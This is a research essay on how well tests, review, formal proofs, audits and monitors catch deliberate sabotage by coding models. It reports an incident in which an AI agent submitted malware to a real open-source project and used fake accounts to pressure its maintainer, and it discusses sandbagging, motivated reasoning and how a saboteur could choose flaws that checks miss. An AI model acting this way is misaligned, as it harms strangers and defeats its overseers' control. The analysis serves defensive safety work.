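In the third row, the saboteur recognises 40 of the 50 survivors but also mistakes 95 of the other 950 changes for survivors. It picks from these 135 candidates, 40 of which survive. The test suite and its average are the same in every row.

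The saboteur's chance could also be lower than 5%. If its aim requires changing one heavily tested calculation, the tests may catch every change that would achieve it. The survival rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the saboteur's chance.

In practice, information about the tests does raise the share of faults that go undetected, as it did when Google's system used past results to choose mutation operators. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on short programs with few tests, language models that had seen the tests produced undetected faults far more often than models that had not.

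### What happens to the founding assumptions

The competent programmer hypothesis fails because nothing obliges a saboteur to stay close to a correct program.

The coupling effect fails differently, because it holds for most complex faults but not all. That is good enough for accidental faults, because developers produce the exceptions only by chance, but a saboteur could look for them.

Mutation testing also relies on the assumption that faults arise without regard to the tests. An honest developer's mistakes are no more likely to fall where the tests are weak, except when the same misunderstanding affects both the code and the tests. The assumption no longer holds when the flaw is deliberate, because a saboteur can choose a flaw that the tests are likely to miss. The average share of mutants the tests catch is then not a sound basis for predicting whether they will catch that flaw.

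Part of the original reasoning still holds when the flaw is deliberate. If a test suite kills every mutant in some class, except those equivalent to the correct program, it will catch any harmful change in that class. A perfect score therefore guarantees detection, but only of the kinds of change that the tool can make. A score of 99% gives no such guarantee, because the saboteur may choose a change from the 1% that the tests miss.

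In practice, teams test only a sample of the possible mutants. Google tests at most one per line, so it can miss a mutant that would survive on a line where the tests kill the others. Such misses hardly affect the average detection rate, but they could matter a great deal if a saboteur were looking for a change the tests don't catch.

### Harmless survivors

Many surviving changes would be useless to a saboteur, who needs one that also does the intended harm. All 35 survivors that Schulte and colleagues checked in a sorting program still sorted correctly. Developers probably test payment code more carefully than log messages. If so, the most harmful changes are more likely than average to be caught, and the survival rate overstates the risk.

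This objection means a useful flaw is harder to find, but the average still doesn't limit what a saboteur can achieve. Suppose a program allows 10,000 small changes, 12% of them survive the tests, half of the survivors are equivalent to the original, and only 1% of the rest would suit the saboteur. That leaves six usable changes, and the saboteur needs only one. These numbers are made up, and a small program with thorough tests could easily have no usable changes, but a large program offers more places to look.

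The protection this gives therefore depends on the size of the program and on how well the saboteur can search it. The published survival rates do not measure either of these, or how many survivors would cause harm that somebody might want.

### Mistakes and hidden tests

A model that misjudges what the tests check may choose a change that fails. In the table, the saboteur's chance of success drops from 30% to 8% if it mistakes 50% of the changes that would fail for survivors, instead of 10%. This could be a substantial protection against a weak model. But it depends on the model being bad at understanding code and tests, and developers are trying to make models better at both for good reasons.

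A team can also hide some tests from the model, as benchmarks usually do. In the example, hiding all the tests could cut the saboteur's chance of success from 100% to around 5%. The chance might stay a little higher, because weaknesses in test suites follow patterns that a saboteur could learn from other projects.

Hiding the tests can keep a saboteur from choosing a flaw to get past them, but it doesn't make the tests more thorough. The audit by Yao and colleagues found many wrong solutions that had passed tests the models usually can't see. A deliberate flaw would still have the same chance of passing hidden tests as an accidental one.

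### Repeated attempts

A saboteur that fails may try again, but each attempt gives the team another chance to notice. Whether repeated attempts help the saboteur or the team depends on how the team responds to the failed ones.

Failing tests are routine in software development. If a team treats every failure as an honest mistake and asks the model to fix it, a failed attempt costs the saboteur nothing. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt gets past the tests, and *r* the chance that a failed attempt leads the team to discover the sabotage and stop it. If the saboteur keeps trying until it succeeds or the team stops it, its overall chance of success is

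*s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*)

With a 5% chance per attempt, the results are as follows.

| Chance that a failed attempt exposes the saboteur | Saboteur's overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 0% | 100% |

This saboteur is no better than a mutation tool at choosing changes, with the same 5% chance of success each time. Its overall chance is 5% only if the team recognises the first failure as sabotage. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that failures have no cumulative effect. A real saboteur might learn from its failures, and a real team might become suspicious after the third strange one.

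The objection is therefore right that repeated attempts add risk for the saboteur, but only if people investigate the failures. The studies of survival rates don't measure *r*, because mutation tools inserted the flaws and nobody needed to investigate intent.

### Reviewers and planted flaws

A similar argument applies to AI reviewers, whose detection rates come mostly from mutants and accidental bugs. An author who wants a flaw to go unnoticed may choose one that reviewers tend to miss. In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of the flaws that other AI systems had planted in open-source software.

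Unlike a test, a person who notices something odd can check the author's other work, ask a colleague or refuse the change, even before finding the flaw. In a case from July 2026, people's suspicion decided the outcome.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times across seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse.

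In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the challenge. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the other nine runs were not separate versions of the same attack. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. These figures come from one challenge under unusual conditions, so they are not an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

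Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the model was trying to complete the challenge and kept looking for a way to do so when the permitted methods failed.

### Who noticed and what stopped it

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* credits a student at the University of Texas at Dallas with discovering the attack and warning the maintainer that the submission contained malware. AISI describes a second discovery by a member of the public, who suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

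AISI's security team found out on 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team running the challenge began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the malicious submission, and ended all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the models' actions in real time.

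The maintainer's refusal kept the code out of the project, but Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's assessment, reports that the model was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its computing allowance and the run ended. It is unclear whether the maintainers would have refused without the outsider's warning.

AISI credited human review and caution about AI-written code with preventing the worst outcomes. It also judged that in several cases people narrowly avoided those outcomes by being alert, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

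The incident illustrates how repeated attempts can increase the risk of being caught. Because the model kept trying, a student, a maintainer and a security team had separate chances to notice, and each noticed something. They would have had fewer chances to notice a single quiet change.

The maintainer's success is weak evidence of how often reviewers would catch a small flaw from a familiar source. The model was an unknown outsider, and it submitted outright malware, which a person could recognise by examining it in isolation. A company's own coding model submits changes all day with the company's approval, and a wrong comparison in a delivery fee calculation doesn't look like malware.

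### Did the model know that its target was real?

Mythos 5 repeatedly described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. If it believed this, its conduct would look more like a serious misunderstanding than a willingness to harm strangers. In its August report, AISI called the evidence mixed, and in October both AISI and Anthropic published experiments on the question.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run for AISI without internet access, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code. They used another AI system to simulate the responses from the outside world. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to that summary as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

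When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the attack, about four additions were enough for it to answer correctly, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when they let it continue the task instead, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Explicitly telling it not to attack worked much better, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

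Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently continued attacks that they called harmful when asked. For some of them, the gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that would let it finish the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, but human developers who use such tools have the same files. All the clearly invalid justifications that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary confusion should sometimes have led to the opposite conclusion.

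This evidence is indirect because the researchers relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect what determined its behaviour. They also lacked information about its training, which they would need to establish the cause.

Anthropic's replays at first seem to contradict AISI's. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from early points in the run. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. In AISI's replays, similar information made no difference.

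The starting point probably explains much of this. AISI resumed the run when the model was about to submit its code, whereas Anthropic's figures of 83% and 13% come from replays that started earlier. When Anthropic started the replay in the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that the model had built up "momentum". The two teams also edited different things, so timing may not explain all of it.

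The model's beliefs matter less for the argument about sabotage than for predicting what the model will do elsewhere. A maintainer who accepts malicious code is no better off if the model that wrote it thought the maintainer was imaginary. But a model that attacks only when it thinks it is in a simulation would be much less dangerous in ordinary work, provided that it could tell the difference.

### How much the test conditions explain

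The instructions in this run mistakenly told Mythos 5 that the intended route to a solution was off limits. Anthropic judged that this made success within the rules "very difficult, if not impossible". It considered the model's overreach somewhat less serious because of the error and because the model had tried permitted methods first. It still called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had not previously seen a model use this kind of deception against real people.

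AISI agrees that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, but it doesn't think the faulty instructions fully explain it. In some runs, models acted similarly even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. Anthropic also compared the incident with another test in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public collection of Python software.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge in 60% of its runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 1% or less for the other four, including the newer Claude models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

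A model can have a low attack rate without objecting to the attack. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for stopping, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 when they stopped. GPT-6 Astra and the newer Claude models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that stops because of an obstacle might continue if the obstacle were removed.

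The simulations make the results hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra labelled the responses it was getting as fabricated in 89% of its runs, so it may behave differently when responses seem real. The newer Claude models flagged a possible alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models have become safer or better at recognising a test.

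### A backdoor that tests and review did not find

The best-known case of sabotage by a human is xz Utils, a widely used set of compression tools that an attacker backdoored in 2024. Yang and colleagues recount that an engineer found the backdoor while investigating slow logins, and that tests and review had not caught it.

Neither this case nor the July incident provides a detection rate for deliberate flaws. Both are on record because somebody found them, and nobody can count the deliberate flaws that nobody has found.

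## What the findings imply for monitoring untrusted coding models

Companies that already use coding models have to decide how much to rely on tests and review without knowing how often either would catch a deliberate flaw. Some AI developers publish a safety claim, which states that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm, along with their evidence for it. Mutation scores and detection rates can provide some of that evidence, but they mostly support narrow claims about how well tests and review work.

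### Claims that the figures can support

In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed the claims behind its conclusions and, for each one, a finding that would cast doubt on it. One claim is that ordinary security measures make backdoors (hidden ways into a system) difficult to insert and use. Anthropic would have to reconsider this claim if a model not much more capable than Opus 4.6 could insert a working backdoor that stayed undetected in production code, even if only when instructed to. Another claim is that people take part in every critical safety and security function. This claim would fail if no expert routinely reviewed the model's work in enough depth to spot serious problems "sufficiently often".

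That phrase describes a detection rate, but Anthropic doesn't give a number. In experiments by Braz and colleagues, a brief instruction raised reviewers' detection rate from 12% to 54%, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on what reviewers are looking for.

A detection rate can support a claim about how well similar reviewers catch similar flaws. It should come with a false alarm rate, because most flags may be wrong when flaws are rare. A mutation score can support a claim that a component's tests would catch most small changes of certain kinds. Neither figure can show that the code is correct or that the model is honest.

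When flaws are planted in an authorised exercise, the checks' failures are more informative than their successes. A single flaw that reaches production disproves the claim that the checks would stop such flaws, but catching a hundred doesn't prove it, because the next one could still get through.

### Multiplying two miss rates

Most code has to pass both tests and review. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the share of flaws that pass both checks only if the misses are unrelated. At Google, 12.5% of mutants survived the tests, and Mahmud's AI reviewers missed 5.6% of the AI-written bugs in 42 hardware designs. With those rates, the share would be 0.125 × 0.056, or 0.7%. With a 65% survival rate, the middle of Facebook's range, it would be 3.6%.

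The general rule is

share passing both = share passing the tests × share *of those* that pass review

The second factor equals the reviewer's overall miss rate only if the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the tests' misses. In the worst case, the tests miss every flaw that the reviewer misses, and 5.6% of flaws pass both checks, eight times as many as in the first calculation.

A smaller overlap still makes a large difference. Suppose one flaw in ten is hard for both tests and reviewers to catch. The split below is made up, but its averages match the published 12.5% and 5.6%.

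| Flaws | Share of all flaws | Pass the tests | Pass review | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 10% | 80% | 38% | 30.4% |
| All | 100% | 12.5% | 5.6% | 3.1% |

Within each group of flaws, whether tests miss a flaw is unrelated to whether reviewers miss it. But across all groups, 3.1% of flaws pass both checks, more than four times the 0.7% expected from multiplying the two average miss rates.

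Real flaws probably do differ in this way. Petrović and colleagues found that a test suite's misses cluster on the same lines. Tests are often thin where nobody thought about a case or knew what the code should do, and a reviewer from the same team may have the same blind spot. If a coding model also writes the tests and a related model reviews the change, one misunderstanding could get past every check.

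The published figures can't show how strongly the misses are related. The calculation needs the miss rate for bugs that tests don't catch, but every bug in Mahmud's benchmark fails its design's tests, so the 5.6% applies only to bugs that tests catch. The defects studied by Pereira and colleagues come closer, because developers had already merged them. The best AI reviewer missed 66% of those defects. Multiplying 66% by 12.5% gives about 8%, and multiplying it by 65% gives about 43%. These results may be too high for ordinary flaws, since most of the defects had presumably got past human reviewers too.

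Tests and reviewers could also tend to miss different flaws, in which case fewer flaws would pass both than the product of their miss rates suggests. Basili and Selby found that testers were better at catching control faults and readers at catching interface faults. Many of Facebook's surviving mutants were probably in code that no test ran, which doesn't make them hard for a reviewer to see. A second check is therefore usually worth having, but multiplying the miss rates doesn't show how much it adds.

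None of these products estimates the risk of sabotage. They combine averages over flaws that weren't selected to be hard to catch, but a saboteur could look for one that both checks tend to miss. They also apply only when a flaw exists, so they don't account for how often a model would plant one or how much harm it would do.

### What happened when Google showed developers surviving mutants

The best long-term evidence that a team can strengthen its tests comes from Google. Petrović and colleagues studied 446,604 files over six years and compared them with about 3.4 million files from projects that used only code coverage. For each file, they counted the earlier changes in which its developers had seen a mutant.

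Developers added or edited more test code with each change as that count rose (rank correlation 0.9). In the projects that used only coverage, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.24). Mutants in later changes also survived less often (−0.50), so the new tests seem to have caught more than the mutants that prompted them. Reviewers asked for fixes to a smaller share of the mutants over time.

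A correlation of 0.9 means that the average amount of testing rose consistently, not that it rose by a large amount. In a typical change, developers added or edited one block of test code during review, compared with none in the coverage projects.

The teams that chose to use the system may already have cared more about testing. Petrović and colleagues checked and rejected several other explanations, including larger code changes and tests written only to raise coverage. They acknowledge that they may have missed others, and all their data come from one company. They measured the effect on tests and mutants, but not on the number of bugs that reached users.

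An untrusted model that saw the surviving mutants would learn where the tests would stay weak until somebody fixed them. Google's researchers had no reason to consider this risk, because the developers in their study presumably wanted to close those gaps.

### Proving that code cannot crash

A test checks a program on one input, while a formal proof can establish that the program has a stated property on every input the proof covers. A computer can check each step of the proof. Writing such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

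Proofs are useful when the author is untrusted because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. If a saboteur planted a flaw that could crash the program on some input, there could be no valid proof that the program never crashes on that input, however carefully the saboteur chose the flaw.

A proof guarantees only what its statement covers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, the small programs through which fuzzers feed inputs to a library. The proofs show that the compiled program exits normally on inputs under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so they might not hold on a machine that behaves differently. They also don't cover code that the entry points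 never reach.

More seriously, no-crash proofs, like fuzzers, miss wrong answers that don't cause a crash. A proof that the online shop's program never crashes would still hold if the program wrongly charged the delivery fee on orders of exactly 50.

A proof could cover the fee if somebody first wrote the shop's policy as a formal statement. But a person or model that had misread the policy would put the same mistake into the statement.

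### Auditing the model

Unlike tests, reviews and proofs, which examine code, an audit examines the model by giving it many tasks and looking for signs that it is trying to do harm. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shortened version of Anthropic's usual audit would identify models they had trained to sabotage the company.

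Researchers prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but had not been trained to hide it. The other two were benign. An automated agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to study the results.

The researcher identified all five models correctly, assigning a probability of sabotage above 97% to each saboteur and below 50% to each benign model. Although random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, luck is an unlikely explanation because the researcher also found clear examples of sabotage by all three saboteurs.

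Working alone, the automated agent singled out only one of the three. It had flagged sabotage in individual transcripts almost every time, but its summaries and average scores obscured that evidence, partly because all five models misbehaved in other ways.

Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the saboteurs were easy to catch. They sometimes did obvious damage, and not only in work for Anthropic. A model whose sabotage always looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, and one that recognised the audit might behave well until it was over. When the researchers had an AI grader look for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, it also found some in the benign models' work, though it found no unmistakable sabotage there. A subtle flaw is therefore weak evidence of intent, even to an auditor who is looking for saboteurs.

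Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes an earlier exercise in which people identified a model's problem even though researchers had gone to great lengths to make it hard to detect. It is the only major exercise in which researchers went to such lengths. In another exercise, an automated audit identified seven of ten models with odd behaviours. One of the three it missed deliberately did poor work on research tasks, which is known as sandbagging. Anthropic notes that this could pass for an ordinary lack of ability, as a subtle flaw in code could.

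### How far Anthropic relies on tests and review

According to the same report, people at Anthropic review code before it enters shared codebases. Those codebases contain the large majority of the important code used directly to develop and run models, but only some research code. A Claude model also reviews proposed changes for common errors, obvious vulnerabilities and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its effects. Where appropriate, automated tests check that new code follows basic security rules, such as one that forbids two machines from communicating.

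Anthropic then rates how much each safeguard contributes to its confidence that the risk is low. These are some of the ratings for the three pathways most relevant to code.

| What the model might do | Model probably wouldn't try | Monitoring, including code review |
|---|---|---|
| Do safety research slightly badly, very often | Moderate | Weak |
| Insert a few costly bugs or tamper with a few experiments | Moderate | Moderate |
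| Insert backdoors for later models to use | Moderate | Moderate |

No safeguard against any of the report's six pathways rates higher than moderate.

Anthropic's best guess is that its automated monitors detect most kinds of misbehaviour by coding agents at a high rate, with the exception of sandbagging. It argues that catching even a low percentage of planted bugs and backdoors would probably be enough, because it would then look for similar attempts and undo them. This could work well if people investigate what they catch, since failed attempts can expose a saboteur. But Anthropic has not evaluated how well its investigations catch misaligned models, and it warns that they may miss subtle cases.

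The argument also depends on the model making more than one attempt. Suppose a model decides independently whether to attack at each of *n* good opportunities. The chance that it attacks exactly once is at most

(1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance of exactly one attack is at most 44% for three opportunities, and this maximum approaches 37% as the number grows. Anthropic concludes that the model will more likely than not attack either never or at least twice. But much of that probability comes from never attacking. With many opportunities and the attack rate that makes a single attack most likely, the model has a 37% chance of never attacking and only a 26% chance of attacking at least twice. If it attacks at all, it has a 58% chance of attacking only once. The calculation therefore gives little support to the idea that a saboteur would usually try again.

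Anthropic publishes detection rates for the monitors, which read transcripts of what AI agents do. The monitors flagged 94% to 97% of the attempts in one set of tests, but almost none that used the best strategy devised by a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) notes in its June progress report that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, and concludes that current models would find it very hard to fool the monitors. Still, the gap between the two rates shows that an average is a poor guide to how often monitors will catch the particular strategy an attacker chooses. Anthropic's description of its code review gives no comparable rates.

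The report on Opus 4.6 also describes how people's attention fades, which the experiments by Braz and colleagues could not measure. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, asks employees to approve some commands before it runs them. Anthropic considered this a weak check, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop being careful. Most users let the tool change code without asking, although employees often skim or read what it writes.

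Claude now writes roughly 90% of the Claude Code team's code, and nobody has a complete mental model of it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). That makes it harder for human reviewers to recognise a change that doesn't belong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes several layers of automated checks and AI review, with human approval depending on risk. The team wants to spend less time on manual review without causing more production incidents. Incident counts would reveal many accidental bugs, but not a planted flaw that has not yet caused harm.

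Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes catastrophic harm as "likely to be mitigated" if a model's misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is unknown and affects the model's behaviour everywhere. A team that treats its coding model as untrusted has to plan for the second case too. Anthropic's overall argument relies heavily on its separate claim that severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely to exist.

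Anthropic is less confident than it was earlier in the year. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Outside criticism

METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 and considered several of its supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR based its own confidence in the model partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. That is useful evidence against frequent, obvious sabotage, but a subtle flaw could easily go unnoticed for longer.

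Outside reviewers can also assess only what a company shows them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. Reviewers with this access can judge whether the company's reasoning is coherent, but they can't measure how many flaws the company's own tests and reviewers miss.

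The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) criticised Anthropic's limited monitoring, saying that all the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating happened in a part of its systems where monitors sampled only 0.2% of activity. At that rate, even a monitor that caught every problem in its sample would have left 99.8% of the activity unchecked.

The blog also highlights a case from the August report in which an employee's AI agents ran without monitoring and one deleted many computing jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.
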